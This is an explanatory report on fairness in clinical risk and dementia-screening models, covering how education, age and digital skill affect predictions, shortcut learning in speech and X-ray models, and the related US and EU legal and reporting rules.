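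Wright and colleagues applied the old and new American equations to 50,123 primary care patients in Tennessee, with deprivation included for nearly all of them. The average predicted risk was 7.5% with the old equations and 3.6% with the new ones. Among patients not already taking statins, the number above the usual treatment threshold of 7.5% fell by 78% overall and by 81% among Black patients.

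Some doctors have suggested lowering the threshold to compensate. At a threshold of 3%, 33% more White patients would be eligible for statins than under the old equations, but 5% fewer Black patients would be. Including deprivation offset only part of the difference between Black and White patients.

The old equations overestimated risk, so these results do not show that the new predictions are wrong. PREVENT also uses newer data and additional features such as kidney function, so replacing race with deprivation cannot explain the whole change.

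Deprivation has only a small effect on the risk PREVENT predicts. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, calculated risks for an otherwise average 50-year-old. Moving from the least deprived tenth of areas to the most deprived raises the ten-year risk from 1.6% to 2.0% for a woman and from 2.5% to 3.3% for a man. By comparison, the woman's risk ranges from 1.4% to 8.2% across the blood pressures they considered.

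This index already covers education, but only as an area average. *Social Determinants of Health and Clinical Outcomes in Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* lists its seven components, which include poverty, overcrowded housing and the share of people with less than 12 years of education. A retired teacher therefore gets the same value as a neighbour who left school at 14.

Kimenai and Shah (2024), in *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores*, consider such mismatches likely to be substantial. They add that researchers do not know which components of deprivation matter most for prediction, and that the scores need regular updates because neighbourhoods become richer or poorer. An area index would be an even cruder substitute for education in a cognitive test, where a person's own schooling helps to interpret the result.

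Individual measures do not always work better. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* tested education, poverty, employment and home ownership in 1,998 Black and White Americans. After accounting for the PREVENT score, only unemployment was strongly associated with death from cardiovascular disease, and adding it improved prediction modestly. But only about 55 participants died of cardiovascular disease in ten years, too few to rule out a moderate effect of education.

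### Net benefit in two education groups

Accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true in screening. Net benefit weighs them differently:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of people and t is the threshold risk, at which the benefits and harms of a referral balance. At a threshold of 20%, t / (1 − t) is 0.25, so finding one ill person offsets four false positives.

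The screening tool in the first invented example flagged 240 ill and 160 healthy people out of 1,000 with less schooling, and 120 ill and 80 healthy people out of 1,000 with more schooling. Its net benefit for people with less schooling is 0.240 − 0.160 × 0.25 = 0.200. The table compares the tool with referring everybody. Referring nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Group | Net benefit of tool | Net benefit of referring everybody | Gain from tool |
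|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less schooling | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| More schooling | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.100 |

A gain of 0.075 is equivalent to finding 75 more ill people per 1,000 with no more false positives. The tool's net benefit is twice as high in the group with less schooling, partly because more people in that group are ill. However, the tool's advantage over the best simple policy is larger in the other group.

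Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues argue that the standard formula is unsuitable for comparing groups, because a policy of treating nobody scores zero everywhere, although it does more harm where illness is common. Their subgroup net benefit starts from the share of healthy people:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − share who are ill + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the value of treating an ill person, as a fraction of the difference between being healthy and having an untreated illness. If λ is 0.2, the tool raises the score from 0.70 to 0.74 for people with less schooling and from 0.80 to 0.82 for people with more, which reduces the gap from 0.10 to 0.08.

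A comparison of diabetes models with and without ethnicity applied this measure to data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank. For Asian participants, the model with ethnicity scored 55 per 10,000 higher than treating nobody, and 32 of those 55 came from including ethnicity. Including it therefore more than doubled the model's benefit for this group, although the gain was modest in absolute terms.

### When the population average misleads

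Comparing models by their average net benefit can lead to the wrong choice, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*. Net benefit uses the value of finding one ill person as its unit. If finding a case helps one group more than another, the average mixes two units.

In their example, two equally large groups have the same threshold, 6.25%. Detecting the illness raises quality of life from 34 to 94 points in the first group, but only from 34 to 79 in the second. Using a model gives a slightly higher average net benefit than treating everybody (0.469 compared with 0.467), but a slightly lower average quality of life (91.49 compared with 91.50), because the model lowers quality of life in the first group by slightly more than it raises it in the second.

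The same could happen with education. Suppose a new set of features changes net benefit by −0.010 for people with less schooling and +0.012 for an equal number with more. Average net benefit rises by 0.001. But if a diagnosis is worth more than 1.2 times as much to people with less schooling, perhaps because it gives them home help they couldn't otherwise afford, the new model does more harm than good.

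Such a reversal can happen only if a change helps one group and harms another. The tool in the table above helps both groups, so referring everybody cannot become the better policy, however much the groups differ in how much they value a diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues also tested a real case, with men and women as the groups. For men, using SCORE2 at a 3% threshold to choose who gets cholesterol-lowering drugs was worse than treating everybody (−0.0016), but for women it was better (+0.0034). The average favours SCORE2 unless the drugs are at least 2.16 times as effective in men as in women. The best estimate was 1.87, so the conclusion held by a fairly small margin. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold to illustrate the problem, not to recommend a treatment policy.

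They note that poor calibration may explain the loss among men, because a well-calibrated model should do at least as well as treating everybody or nobody. This is another reason to check calibration separately at each level of education. If a model that omits education underestimates the risk of people with less schooling, adding it may remove the conflict between the groups.

### Questions that should decide the choice

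If the label is more accurate at some levels of education than others, developers should address that before choosing features. Manski cites advice from Obermeyer and colleagues to focus on what an algorithm predicts rather than which variables it uses, because a model with the wrong target will be biased whatever its features.

Whether to include schooling in a model depends on why it predicts the label. It is useful if it affects the risk of illness or test performance, but not if it mainly affects who gets a diagnosis. When the problem is test performance, a test that is easier to understand might be a better solution.

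The best choice of features may depend on what happens to the people the tool flags. Horsfall and colleagues describe guidance from a panel of 14 experts that separates decisions shared by a doctor and patient from the rationing of scarce care. For shared decisions, the main concern is that risk estimates are accurate in every group. When care is rationed, accurate estimates may still lead to an unfair distribution, and changing the threshold may help more than changing the features. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues limited lung cancer scans to 3% of people, using different thresholds for the most deprived fifth changed that group's score by up to 4.2 per 10,000, but the overall score by only 0.8.

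Developers can find out whose results would change by training the model with education, without it, and with digital skill instead, then comparing errors and net benefit in each group. They need to record all of these features, even if the final model leaves some out, because otherwise they cannot detect errors like those in the tablet example. Licoppe and colleagues similarly suggest that race may be more appropriate for checking a model than for making its predictions.

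Whether to include a feature depends partly on whether the clinic can measure it reliably and whether it will keep its meaning. Years of schooling meet both conditions more easily than digital skill does. A more direct measure may also be available. Manski expects that better information about genes and environment could make race unnecessary in some risk assessments. In cognitive screening, a short reading test or a practice session on the tablet might similarly replace education or digital skill.

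## Models that infer age or education from speech and images

Removing age and education from a model's inputs is less effective when the model uses recordings or scans, because these can still contain signs of both. Speech tends to slow down with age, for example, and word choice varies with schooling. A model can learn such patterns without being given anyone's age or education. Whether it relies on them to make a diagnosis is a separate, harder question.

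### Encoding a trait and using it

A neural network converts a recording or image into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and calculates its prediction from that list. To test whether the representation contains information about age, researchers keep the network fixed and train a second, simpler model to predict age from the numbers. If the second model does better than guessing, the representation encodes age.

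This shows that the information is available, but the network may not use it in the diagnosis. If it does, the effect can be good or bad. Suppose healthy people pause 10 times a minute at age 70 and 14 times at age 85, and dementia adds 4 pauses at either age. A model that flags everyone with more than 12 pauses catches every ill person but also flags every healthy 85-year-old. If it could infer age from the pitch of the voice, it could use a cutoff of 12 at age 70 and 16 at age 85, and make no mistakes. But it could also learn to flag anyone who sounds 85, if most people of that age in its training data had dementia.

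Age can be recovered from both models that infer it, but only one misuses it. The model that ignores age is also unfair to healthy 85-year-olds. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue images, therefore treats recoverable traits as ones that models could use, and researchers should test whether they do.

### Insurance type in chest X-rays

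In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), a model predicted a social trait, patients' insurance type, from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.70. The edges of bones and joints mattered most to the prediction, which suggests that the model was recognising age. Most Americans get public insurance at 65, so age alone predicts insurance type fairly well.

Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, tried to rule this out. They included only patients under 65 and only X-rays labelled as showing no disease. Their best model distinguished public from private insurance with an AUC of 0.70 in one hospital's data and 0.68 in another's. When they assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to 0.51.

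A model that used only age, sex and race reached 0.59, so Chen and colleagues conclude that these traits do not explain the result. However, they had sorted ages into three bands, the youngest covering ages 1 to 39. If the comparison model used these bands, the X-rays may have contained more precise information about age than that model received.

The signal was spread across the image. Blacking out any one of nine squares lowered the AUC by less than 0.02, so cropping would not remove the signal. Chen and colleagues suspect that nutrition, stress and access to care leave faint marks on the body, but they also mention differences in equipment and positioning as possible explanations.

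These models were trained to predict insurance, so the results do not show that a model trained to detect disease uses insurance information. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that diagnostic X-ray models missed disease more often in patients with Medicaid. But such a gap could also arise because insurance groups differ in age or attend different hospitals.

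### The 2018 warning about age and dementia

Zhu, Novikova and Rudzicz (2018) described an early version of the problem for language in *Deconfounding age effects with fair representation learning when assessing dementia*. Ageing and dementia both change how people speak, and the people with dementia in a typical dataset are older than the controls. A classifier can therefore score well partly by recognising older speakers. They mainly used picture descriptions from the Pitt corpus and calculated 413 features from them, such as the ratio of pauses to words and vocabulary richness.

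Their direct evidence that a network can recover age is weak. The network's estimates were off by 15.5 years on average, but the standard deviation of the speakers' ages was 9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone would have given an average error of 9 years or less.

Their remedy trains two networks against each other. The first compresses the features into a short representation for the classifier, and the second, the adversary, tries to predict age from that representation. Training rewards the first network when the adversary fails. The simplest version reduced accuracy from 77% to 75% and the gap between younger and older speakers from 0.17 to 0.08, where the gap is the difference in false-positive rates plus the difference in miss rates. These gaps varied widely between rounds of testing, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.07.

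Zhu and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy as confirmation that the original classifier relied on age. Accuracy could also have dropped because real signs of dementia that resemble ageing were lost.

They also tried correcting each of the 413 features for age by subtracting the part that age predicts in healthy people. This left a gap of 0.16 or 0.21, depending on the equation, so it helped little or not at all.

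### Two speech models and 2,058 people

*The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, January 2026) reported how two newer models performed by age, education, gender and language. The data came from a US National Institute on Aging competition that combined ten collections of recordings. Each recording was cut to 30 seconds or less. Of the 2,058 speakers, 1,140 were healthy, 268 had mild cognitive impairment and 650 had Alzheimer's disease. The test set contained 412 of the speakers.

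One model, SpeechCARE, analyses the sound and the transcript separately and adjusts their weights for each speaker. The other adapts Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. Neither received the speaker's age or education. Their overall F1 scores, a summary of accuracy, were almost equal at about 71%.

Haghbin and colleagues report the group results as a "true-positive rate", which is the average of three shares: healthy people classified as healthy, people with mild impairment classified as mildly impaired, and people with Alzheimer's disease classified as having it. It is therefore not sensitivity in the usual sense. Random guessing would give 33%. Classifying a person with mild impairment as having Alzheimer's counts as an error, although a screening programme would be right to flag that person.

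On this measure, both models scored about 46% for people over 80, compared with 77% to 83% for younger groups. Their main weakness was mild impairment, which SpeechCARE recognised in 12.2% of the people over 80 who had it and the Whisper model in 14.4%. These percentages are consistent with 18 such people being tested in each of five training runs, which would mean the models typically recognised two or three of the 18.

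Among the education groups, people with graduate degrees had the worst results, at 45.8% with SpeechCARE and 43.8% with the Whisper model. They also had higher false-positive rates. Cognitive reserve, which might hide illness in educated speakers, would not explain the extra false positives. Haghbin and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few people with graduate degrees.

About 11% of speakers had a recorded graduate degree, which would be roughly 47 people in the test set, perhaps six of them with mild impairment. One more correct answer among those six would raise the group's average by five to six percentage points. The published confidence intervals do not reflect the uncertainty from having so few people, because they cover only the variation between training runs on the same people.

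Education was also missing for 35% of speakers. Haghbin and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates based on age, gender and language. These add no information about schooling beyond those three variables, so the comparison by education is partly a comparison by age and language. The results by education are much less reliable than those by age.

### A dataset in which every Mandarin speaker was impaired

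All 43 Mandarin speakers in the data had mild cognitive impairment. Both models learned to give nearly every Mandarin speaker that diagnosis, which was always right in this dataset, but they would almost certainly give it to a healthy Mandarin speaker too.

The usual checks cannot reveal this shortcut. The models' detection rate for mild impairment was close to 100% among Mandarin speakers, so the models appeared to work best for this group. The dataset contained no healthy Mandarin speakers, so it could not provide a meaningful false-positive rate for them.

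The shortcut also improves the overall results, because Mandarin speakers make up 16% of the people with mild impairment. Zolnoori, Azadmaleki and colleagues (2025), who built SpeechCARE, report in *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge* that it detected 73% of mild impairment cases when they compared those cases with healthy people. If 16% of the cases in the test set were Mandarin speakers and the model detected them all, it detected only about 68% of the others.

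Reweighting the data cannot solve the problem either. It can reduce the influence of the 43 impaired speakers, but there are no healthy speakers to give more weight. Haghbin and colleagues instead trained the models further on another Mandarin collection, with 47 impaired and 40 healthy people. Both models then reached an F1 score of about 83% in a test of only 19 new speakers from that collection.

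The Spanish recordings had a less extreme version of the same problem. Over 90% were of sentences read aloud, which may reveal less about memory and language than describing a picture. SpeechCARE scored 44.5% for Spanish speakers and 57.0% for English speakers. Because language is partly a proxy for the task, these scores do not show that the model would still do worse for Spanish speakers if everyone did the same task.

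### What the remedies gained and cost

Haghbin and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the gaps. One was to add altered copies of recordings from groups with poor results, for example by keeping the words and changing the voice (voice conversion). For people over 80, voice conversion raised SpeechCARE's average from 46.2% to 50.0%. It made little difference to the Whisper model, and when they applied it to graduates' recordings, that model's result fell from 43.8% to 40.7%.

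Reweighting helped both models more than an adversary like the one in the 2018 study, which left the main gaps close to where they started. Reweighting gives extra weight in training to combinations of group and diagnosis that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. With it, the averages for people over 80 rose to 59.4% for SpeechCARE and 55.1% for the Whisper model.

Voice conversion combined with reweighting by age worked best for SpeechCARE, while reweighting by language alone worked best for the Whisper model. The table shows the average rate before and after each remedy.

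| Group | SpeechCARE: before, after | Whisper model: before, after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Over 80 | 46.2%, 61.4% | 46.5%, 57.8% |
| Graduate degree | 45.8%, 62.4% | 43.8%, 50.9% |
| Spanish speakers | 44.5%, 43.2% | 47.9%, 53.6% |
| English speakers | 57.0%, 66.0% | 62.3%, 67.5% |
| Women | 57.7%, 69.9% | 60.2%, 68.1% |
| Men | 57.2%, 62.3% | 60.4%, 62.5% |

The remedies widened the gap between men and women from less than one percentage point to nearly eight with SpeechCARE and nearly six with the Whisper model. With SpeechCARE, the gap between English and Spanish speakers also widened. Adding a separate language network trained only on Spanish raised SpeechCARE's result for Spanish speakers to 53.3%, but the Whisper model's design did not allow for one.

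People aged 66 to 80 scored 68% to 69% after the remedies, below the 77% to 83% that the abstract gives for younger groups. Either the remedies made results worse for the older group, or the abstract's range mainly describes the youngest speakers.

An average can also rise while recognition of some diagnoses gets worse. Voice conversion raised SpeechCARE's average for people over 80 by 3.8 points, to 50.0%, and raised its recognition of mild impairment from 12.2% to 32.2%. Given these figures, the mean recognition rate for healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease must have fallen from about 63% to 59%.

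Setting separate thresholds for each age group raised the Whisper model's average for people over 80 to 59.3%, but lowered it to 68.3% for those aged 46 to 65. Separate thresholds also require the clinic to know each person's age, whereas reweighting needs ages only during training.

### Shortcut testing

None of these results shows whether the speech models did worse for older people because they were inferring age. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed a method for answering that kind of question. They define a shortcut as an effect of a trait that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. A model may therefore use age legitimately if age helps identify the disease.

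Their main example is a model that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. They first measured how much information about age the model encoded. A simple model trained on the effusion model's representation predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age.

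Next, they measured unfairness by estimating how a patient's chance of being flagged changed with age, separately for patients with and without the condition. In the three X-ray models they tested, the odds of being flagged changed by roughly 11% to 22% per decade of age. These two measurements show that the model encodes age and is unfair, but not that encoding age causes the unfairness.

The test varies how strongly the model encodes age. Brown and colleagues trained new versions of the model with a second task, predicting age. Training adjusted the shared part of the network to improve the age predictions in some versions, which strengthened its encoding of age, and to worsen them in others, which weakened it. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, 125 in total.

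Finally, they checked whether models that encoded age more strongly were less fair, excluding models with an AUC below 0.8. Fairness should fall as the encoding gets stronger if the diagnosis relies on age as a shortcut, but changing the encoding should make no consistent difference if it is incidental.

They repeated the test after removing some patients to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. Stronger encoding of age means a smaller error in predicting it, so a negative correlation in the table means that stronger encoding goes with more unfairness.

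| Data | Correlation | p-value | Evidence of a shortcut |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Effusion, original data | −0.22 | 0.016 | Yes, weak |
| Effusion, ill patients 11 years older | −0.67 | below 0.001 | Yes, strong |
| Effusion, ages balanced | 0.12 | 0.22 | No |
| Acne, in a model for skin conditions | −0.18 | 0.075 | No |

How strongly a model encoded age was a poor guide to how unfair it was. Among models that predicted age with an error of about nine years, those trained on balanced data were almost perfectly fair, with a difference of 1.6% per decade, compared with 47% for those trained on the data with the 11-year gap. The less fair models also had a slightly higher AUC (0.90 compared with 0.88), so a developer who looked at AUC alone would have preferred them.

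The acne model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age did not reliably change its fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older people or less accurate labels. A weak shortcut remains possible, though, because the correlation between age encoding and fairness was close to the one they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data.

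A positive result shows that a shortcut is present in a particular training set-up, but does not measure how large it is or how many patients it harms. A model can still be unfair if the result is negative. The test can also mislead if the new versions do not differ enough in how strongly they encode the trait, or if some groups are too small to measure fairness reliably. It requires each person's age or education, and because it calculates unfairness from the labels, it cannot detect bias that a model has learned from biased diagnoses.

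The adversary in the speech study resembles one half of this test, since it penalises a network for encoding age. If age were the main shortcut, weakening its encoding should have narrowed the gap, but the gap hardly changed. This suggests that other causes matter more, such as the real difficulty of distinguishing mild impairment from ordinary ageing at 85. The evidence is weak because Haghbin and colleagues did not train a full range of models and compare their fairness with how strongly they encoded age.

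### Baselines, balanced data and new sites

A simpler check is to train a model on the personal variables alone. If it does almost as well as the full model, the recording or scan may be adding little. Zolnoori and colleagues trained a model on age, gender and education and got an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for voice and transcript together.

The AUC of 0.72 probably overstates what the personal variables contribute. Zolnoori and colleagues pooled all three diagnoses to calculate their headline AUC. If they did the same here, a model that gave everyone identical probabilities, equal to the overall frequency of each diagnosis, would score about 0.71. Accuracy also suggests that the personal variables contribute little, since they classified 55.7% of people correctly and calling everyone healthy would be correct for about 55.4%.

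They also added the variables to the speech model one at a time. Adding age raised accuracy from 70.5% to 72.1%, or about seven more people classified correctly in the test set, which suggests the model had not extracted everything useful about age from the voice. Adding education lowered accuracy to 69.2%, perhaps because so many of the education values were estimates.

This baseline left out language, the speaking task and the collection each recording came from. Including language would have exposed the Mandarin shortcut, because the baseline would have classified all 43 speakers correctly without any audio. Developers should include in the baseline any variable that might reveal how researchers assembled the dataset.

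Balancing the data directly reduces the link between a trait and the diagnosis. In the effusion study, it made the models fairer without lowering AUC. But balance does not guarantee equal performance. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, trained a language model on transcripts from the Pitt corpus and found a difference of 0.055 between men and women in how well it detected dementia. After they balanced the data by gender and diagnosis, the difference was 0.068. Illness may affect the speech of men and women differently, which balancing cannot change.

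Testing at a new site can expose shortcuts that depend on one clinic's patients or microphones. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained a model on one public dataset and tested it on another, then did the reverse. Both datasets are balanced by age and gender, and people in both describe the same picture. This is a reasonable test of whether a model works for new speakers and recording conditions, but a shortcut based on education could work equally well in both datasets.

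Pooling data from different hospitals before testing makes errors harder to interpret. In the X-ray data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, all 552 Hispanic patients in the test sets came from one hospital, so an apparent difference between ethnic groups could be a difference between hospitals. They therefore compared racial groups within each hospital.

Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial difference in AUC within a hospital for any of their 117 X-ray models. But with a single threshold for all patients, the false-positive rate differed significantly for 107 of the models in one hospital and 54 in the other. The models ranked patients about equally well in each group, but some groups had higher scores overall. They recommend examining the thresholds before retraining a model. The gains from separate thresholds in the speech study suggest that thresholds explain part of its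 age gap too.

A developer can test a language model that reads written cases by changing only the stated education or income and comparing the answers. This shows whether the model uses those stated details, but not whether it infers schooling from a patient's vocabulary. Rewriting the patient's words to sound less educated could also change the evidence of illness.

### Deleting the weights tied to a confounder

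Sheng and colleagues propose removing a trait from a model after training. They train one copy of BERT, a pretrained language model, to detect dementia from transcripts, and an identical copy to predict gender from the transcripts of healthy people. They then record how much training changed each copy's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Finally, they take the weights that changed most in both copies and set them to zero in the dementia model.

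One study trained a model to detect dementia from speech, using data in which 83% of the men and 17% of the women had dementia. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that had learned to treat male speech as a sign of dementia would do badly. Deleting 10% of the model's weights reduced the difference in false-positive rates between men and women from 23 percentage points to 3.

This lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.83 to 0.80. The area measures how well the model ranks ill people above healthy ones, and chance here is 0.5. Deleting every weight linked to gender, including those that also mattered for dementia, lowered performance more.

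These figures come from a small dataset. The researchers had one transcript from each of 290 people and had to reuse many transcripts to create the imbalance. A test set of 150 transcripts with the reversed pattern would include only about 12 from healthy women, so misclassifying one more of them would raise that group's false-positive rate by about eight percentage points.

Sheng and colleagues tested only gender, although they say the method could handle traits with more than two categories. Removing age would probably reduce accuracy more than removing gender, because ageing and dementia change speech in similar ways and the model is likely to use many of the same weights to detect both. Removing education would require reliable records of schooling. In the data from the 2026 speech study, a third of the education values are estimates from age, gender and language, so the method would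 partly delete the weights for those traits instead.

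## Legal duties and reporting standards

Many countries prohibit age discrimination in at least some areas of life, but education and digital skill rarely appear on their lists of protected characteristics. If a hospital used a different cutoff for people over 75, it might have to justify that in court. It usually would not have to justify a different cutoff for people who left school at 14, unless the policy put a protected group at a disadvantage.

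### How a rule about age can reach digital skill

That exception comes from the law on indirect discrimination. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a policy that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a policy by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act covers age discrimination against adults in services, including health care.

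Suppose a screening tool uses digital skill but not age, and misses 30% of ill people with low skill and 10% of ill people with high skill. If 20% of ill people under 75 and 70% of older ill people have low skill, the tool misses 14% of the younger group and 24% of the older one. Older patients could argue that this is indirect age discrimination. The provider would have a good defence if adjusting for digital skill made the scores more accurate and no practical alternative missed fewer older people. The defence would be weaker if a practice session on the tablet would have worked as well as the adjustment. Schooling raises the same issue, because older generations usually had less schooling.

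European Union directives define indirect discrimination similarly, but the one that covers age applies only to employment. Protection from age discrimination in health care therefore depends mostly on national law.

In the United States, Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulations under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 effectively set a legal test for proxies. A health programme that receives federal money can generally use age in place of another characteristic only if it needs to know that characteristic, age approximates it reasonably well, and measuring it directly in each person is impractical. Age would probably fail this test as a substitute for digital skill, which a short practice task can measure. It is more likely to pass as a substitute for the risk of brain disease, since scanning everyone would be expensive.

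The same regulations allow a programme to use a factor other than age, even if it affects age groups unequally, when the factor is directly and substantially related to the programme's normal operation. Digital skill could qualify if it helps clinicians interpret a tablet test. This is harder to argue if skill merely predicted diagnoses in the training data.

### The American rule on decision support tools

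A more specific rule, 45 CFR 92.210, has applied to clinical tools since 2024. It is one of the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Hospitals, other health care providers and health insurers must comply, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

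*Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) prohibits organisations from using decision support tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with input variables that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The ban took effect on July 5, 2024, and organisations had until May 1, 2025 to comply with the other two duties.

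The rule's definition of a tool includes non-automated methods that support clinical decisions, so it covers both neural networks and printed tables that correct MoCA scores for age. Using age is not in itself a violation, but the hospital has to know that the tool uses it and consider whether this could lead to discrimination.

Years of schooling and digital skill are not among the six characteristics. If a hospital's tool uses no other personal variables, the hospital probably has no specific duty to identify or examine it, even if the tool misses more older people. The general ban still applies, but someone has to notice the problem first. The same gap exists for a speech model that infers age from a voice without receiving age as an input.

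The rule also does not limit differences in error rates or specify a fairness measure. A hospital could defend a tool because its predicted risks are equally well calibrated at every age, while a patient could object that its sensitivity is lower for older people. When illness is more common in one group, an imperfect tool can rarely meet both standards, so regulators or courts would have to decide which matters more.

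In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 regulations that concern gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among them, and HHS confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2026) that the other provisions remain in force.

The law on indirect racial discrimination has changed more. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability (liability for unintended unequal effects) under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color and national origin. The Justice Department had already removed similar provisions from its own regulations in a December 2025 rule (Federal Register, 2025).

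If a tool misses more Hispanic patients because it relies on years of schooling, HHS now needs evidence under Title VI that the discrimination was intentional, though it will still consider statistical disparities as part of that evidence. The change's effect on Section 1557 is less clear, since that law has its own regulations but its prohibited grounds come from Title VI and other laws. HHS announced no change to its age regulations, so a claim about unintended effects currently has a firmer basis for age than for race.

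### Disclosure of a predictive tool's inputs

A hospital can examine a tool's input variables only if it knows what they are. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has helped by requiring developers of certified health record software to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools they supply with it. These include the intended use, target population, known risks, training data, inputs and external validation, according to Covington (2026), another law firm.

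These disclosures cover more than the non-discrimination rule does. They include whether a tool uses date of birth or data on social determinants of health, a category that can include education. A hospital could learn that a tool used education even though education is not a protected characteristic. A questionnaire about smartphones is less certain to count as data on social determinants.

The requirement is about to end under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5. ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme for health record software, is removing or revising many of the programme's conditions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the rule abolishes the 31 source attributes from December 28, 2026, along with a duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The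 final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, compared with 34 in the proposal, but keeps the proposed cuts to AI disclosure.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the non-discrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, which makes low use at the bedside a weak reason to remove the disclosures. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's device review.

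Hospitals still have to look for inputs that measure age, but many will depend on developers to disclose them voluntarily. Hospitals can make disclosure a condition of purchase, and if they also want to know about inputs that measure schooling and digital skill, they should name both in the contract. A large hospital group will find it easier to insist on this than a small clinic will.

### Bias and data quality in the EU AI Act

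The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts most of the responsibility on the developer instead of the hospital. It classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs one, so a cognitive screening tool would normally be high-risk.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the tool is for and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. A developer who uses dementia diagnoses as labels should therefore consider whether those diagnoses measure dementia equally well in people with different levels of schooling.

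Developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, harm fundamental rights or affect people's health and safety, and take suitable steps to prevent or reduce them. The reference to health and safety matters for education and digital skill because a tool that more often misses illness in people with little schooling can endanger their health, whether or not the law protects them as a group. The instructions for users must also describe performance in specific groups "when appropriate", which leaves the developer some discretion about which groups to report.

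The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. Developers must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

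These conditions apply to the special categories in European data protection law, such as ethnicity, religion and health. Age, schooling and digital skill are not special categories, so developers can collect them for bias checks under the ordinary rules on personal data. But a dementia diagnosis is health data, and developers need both diagnoses and schooling records to calculate sensitivity at each level of schooling. A developer who already has a legal basis for using the diagnoses to train and test the tool has little excuse for failing to record schooling.

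Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would begin for medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, they do not yet apply in December 2026. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would no longer apply directly.

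### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Research guidelines have no legal force unless a regulator or contract adopts them, but they are more specific about prediction models than either law. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline, gives authors a checklist of 27 items. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, gives people who assess finished studies 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated. The questions are grouped under participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

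Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should explain how they chose the initial set of predictors (the guidelines' word for features), define each one, and describe how and when they measured it. If a measurement depends on someone's judgement, authors should describe the people who made the judgement and report any steps taken to keep them from knowing the outcome. These items would have drawn attention to the caregivers' ratings of focus in the Vigo chatbot study.

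Fairness items appear throughout the checklist. Authors should describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups, say whether they assessed the outcome consistently across groups, and explain any methods they used to make the model fairer. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. But authors choose the subgroups, so they could report results by sex and race and leave out education.

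PROBAST+AI builds on an earlier tool, PROBAST, whose users check whether the outcome definition excluded the predictors. This check matters when doctors diagnose impairment with an education-corrected score and a classifier then uses education as a feature, because education has already helped determine the label.

### How often researchers report fairness

The 2025 review by Rountree and colleagues found no fairness measures in 45 influential papers, 23 on heart disease and 22 on COVID-19. Only 8 of the 45 included separate models for men and women. None of the 24 papers with data on race or ethnicity included separate models for those groups, and in 18 of them more than half of the participants belonged to a single racial or ethnic group.

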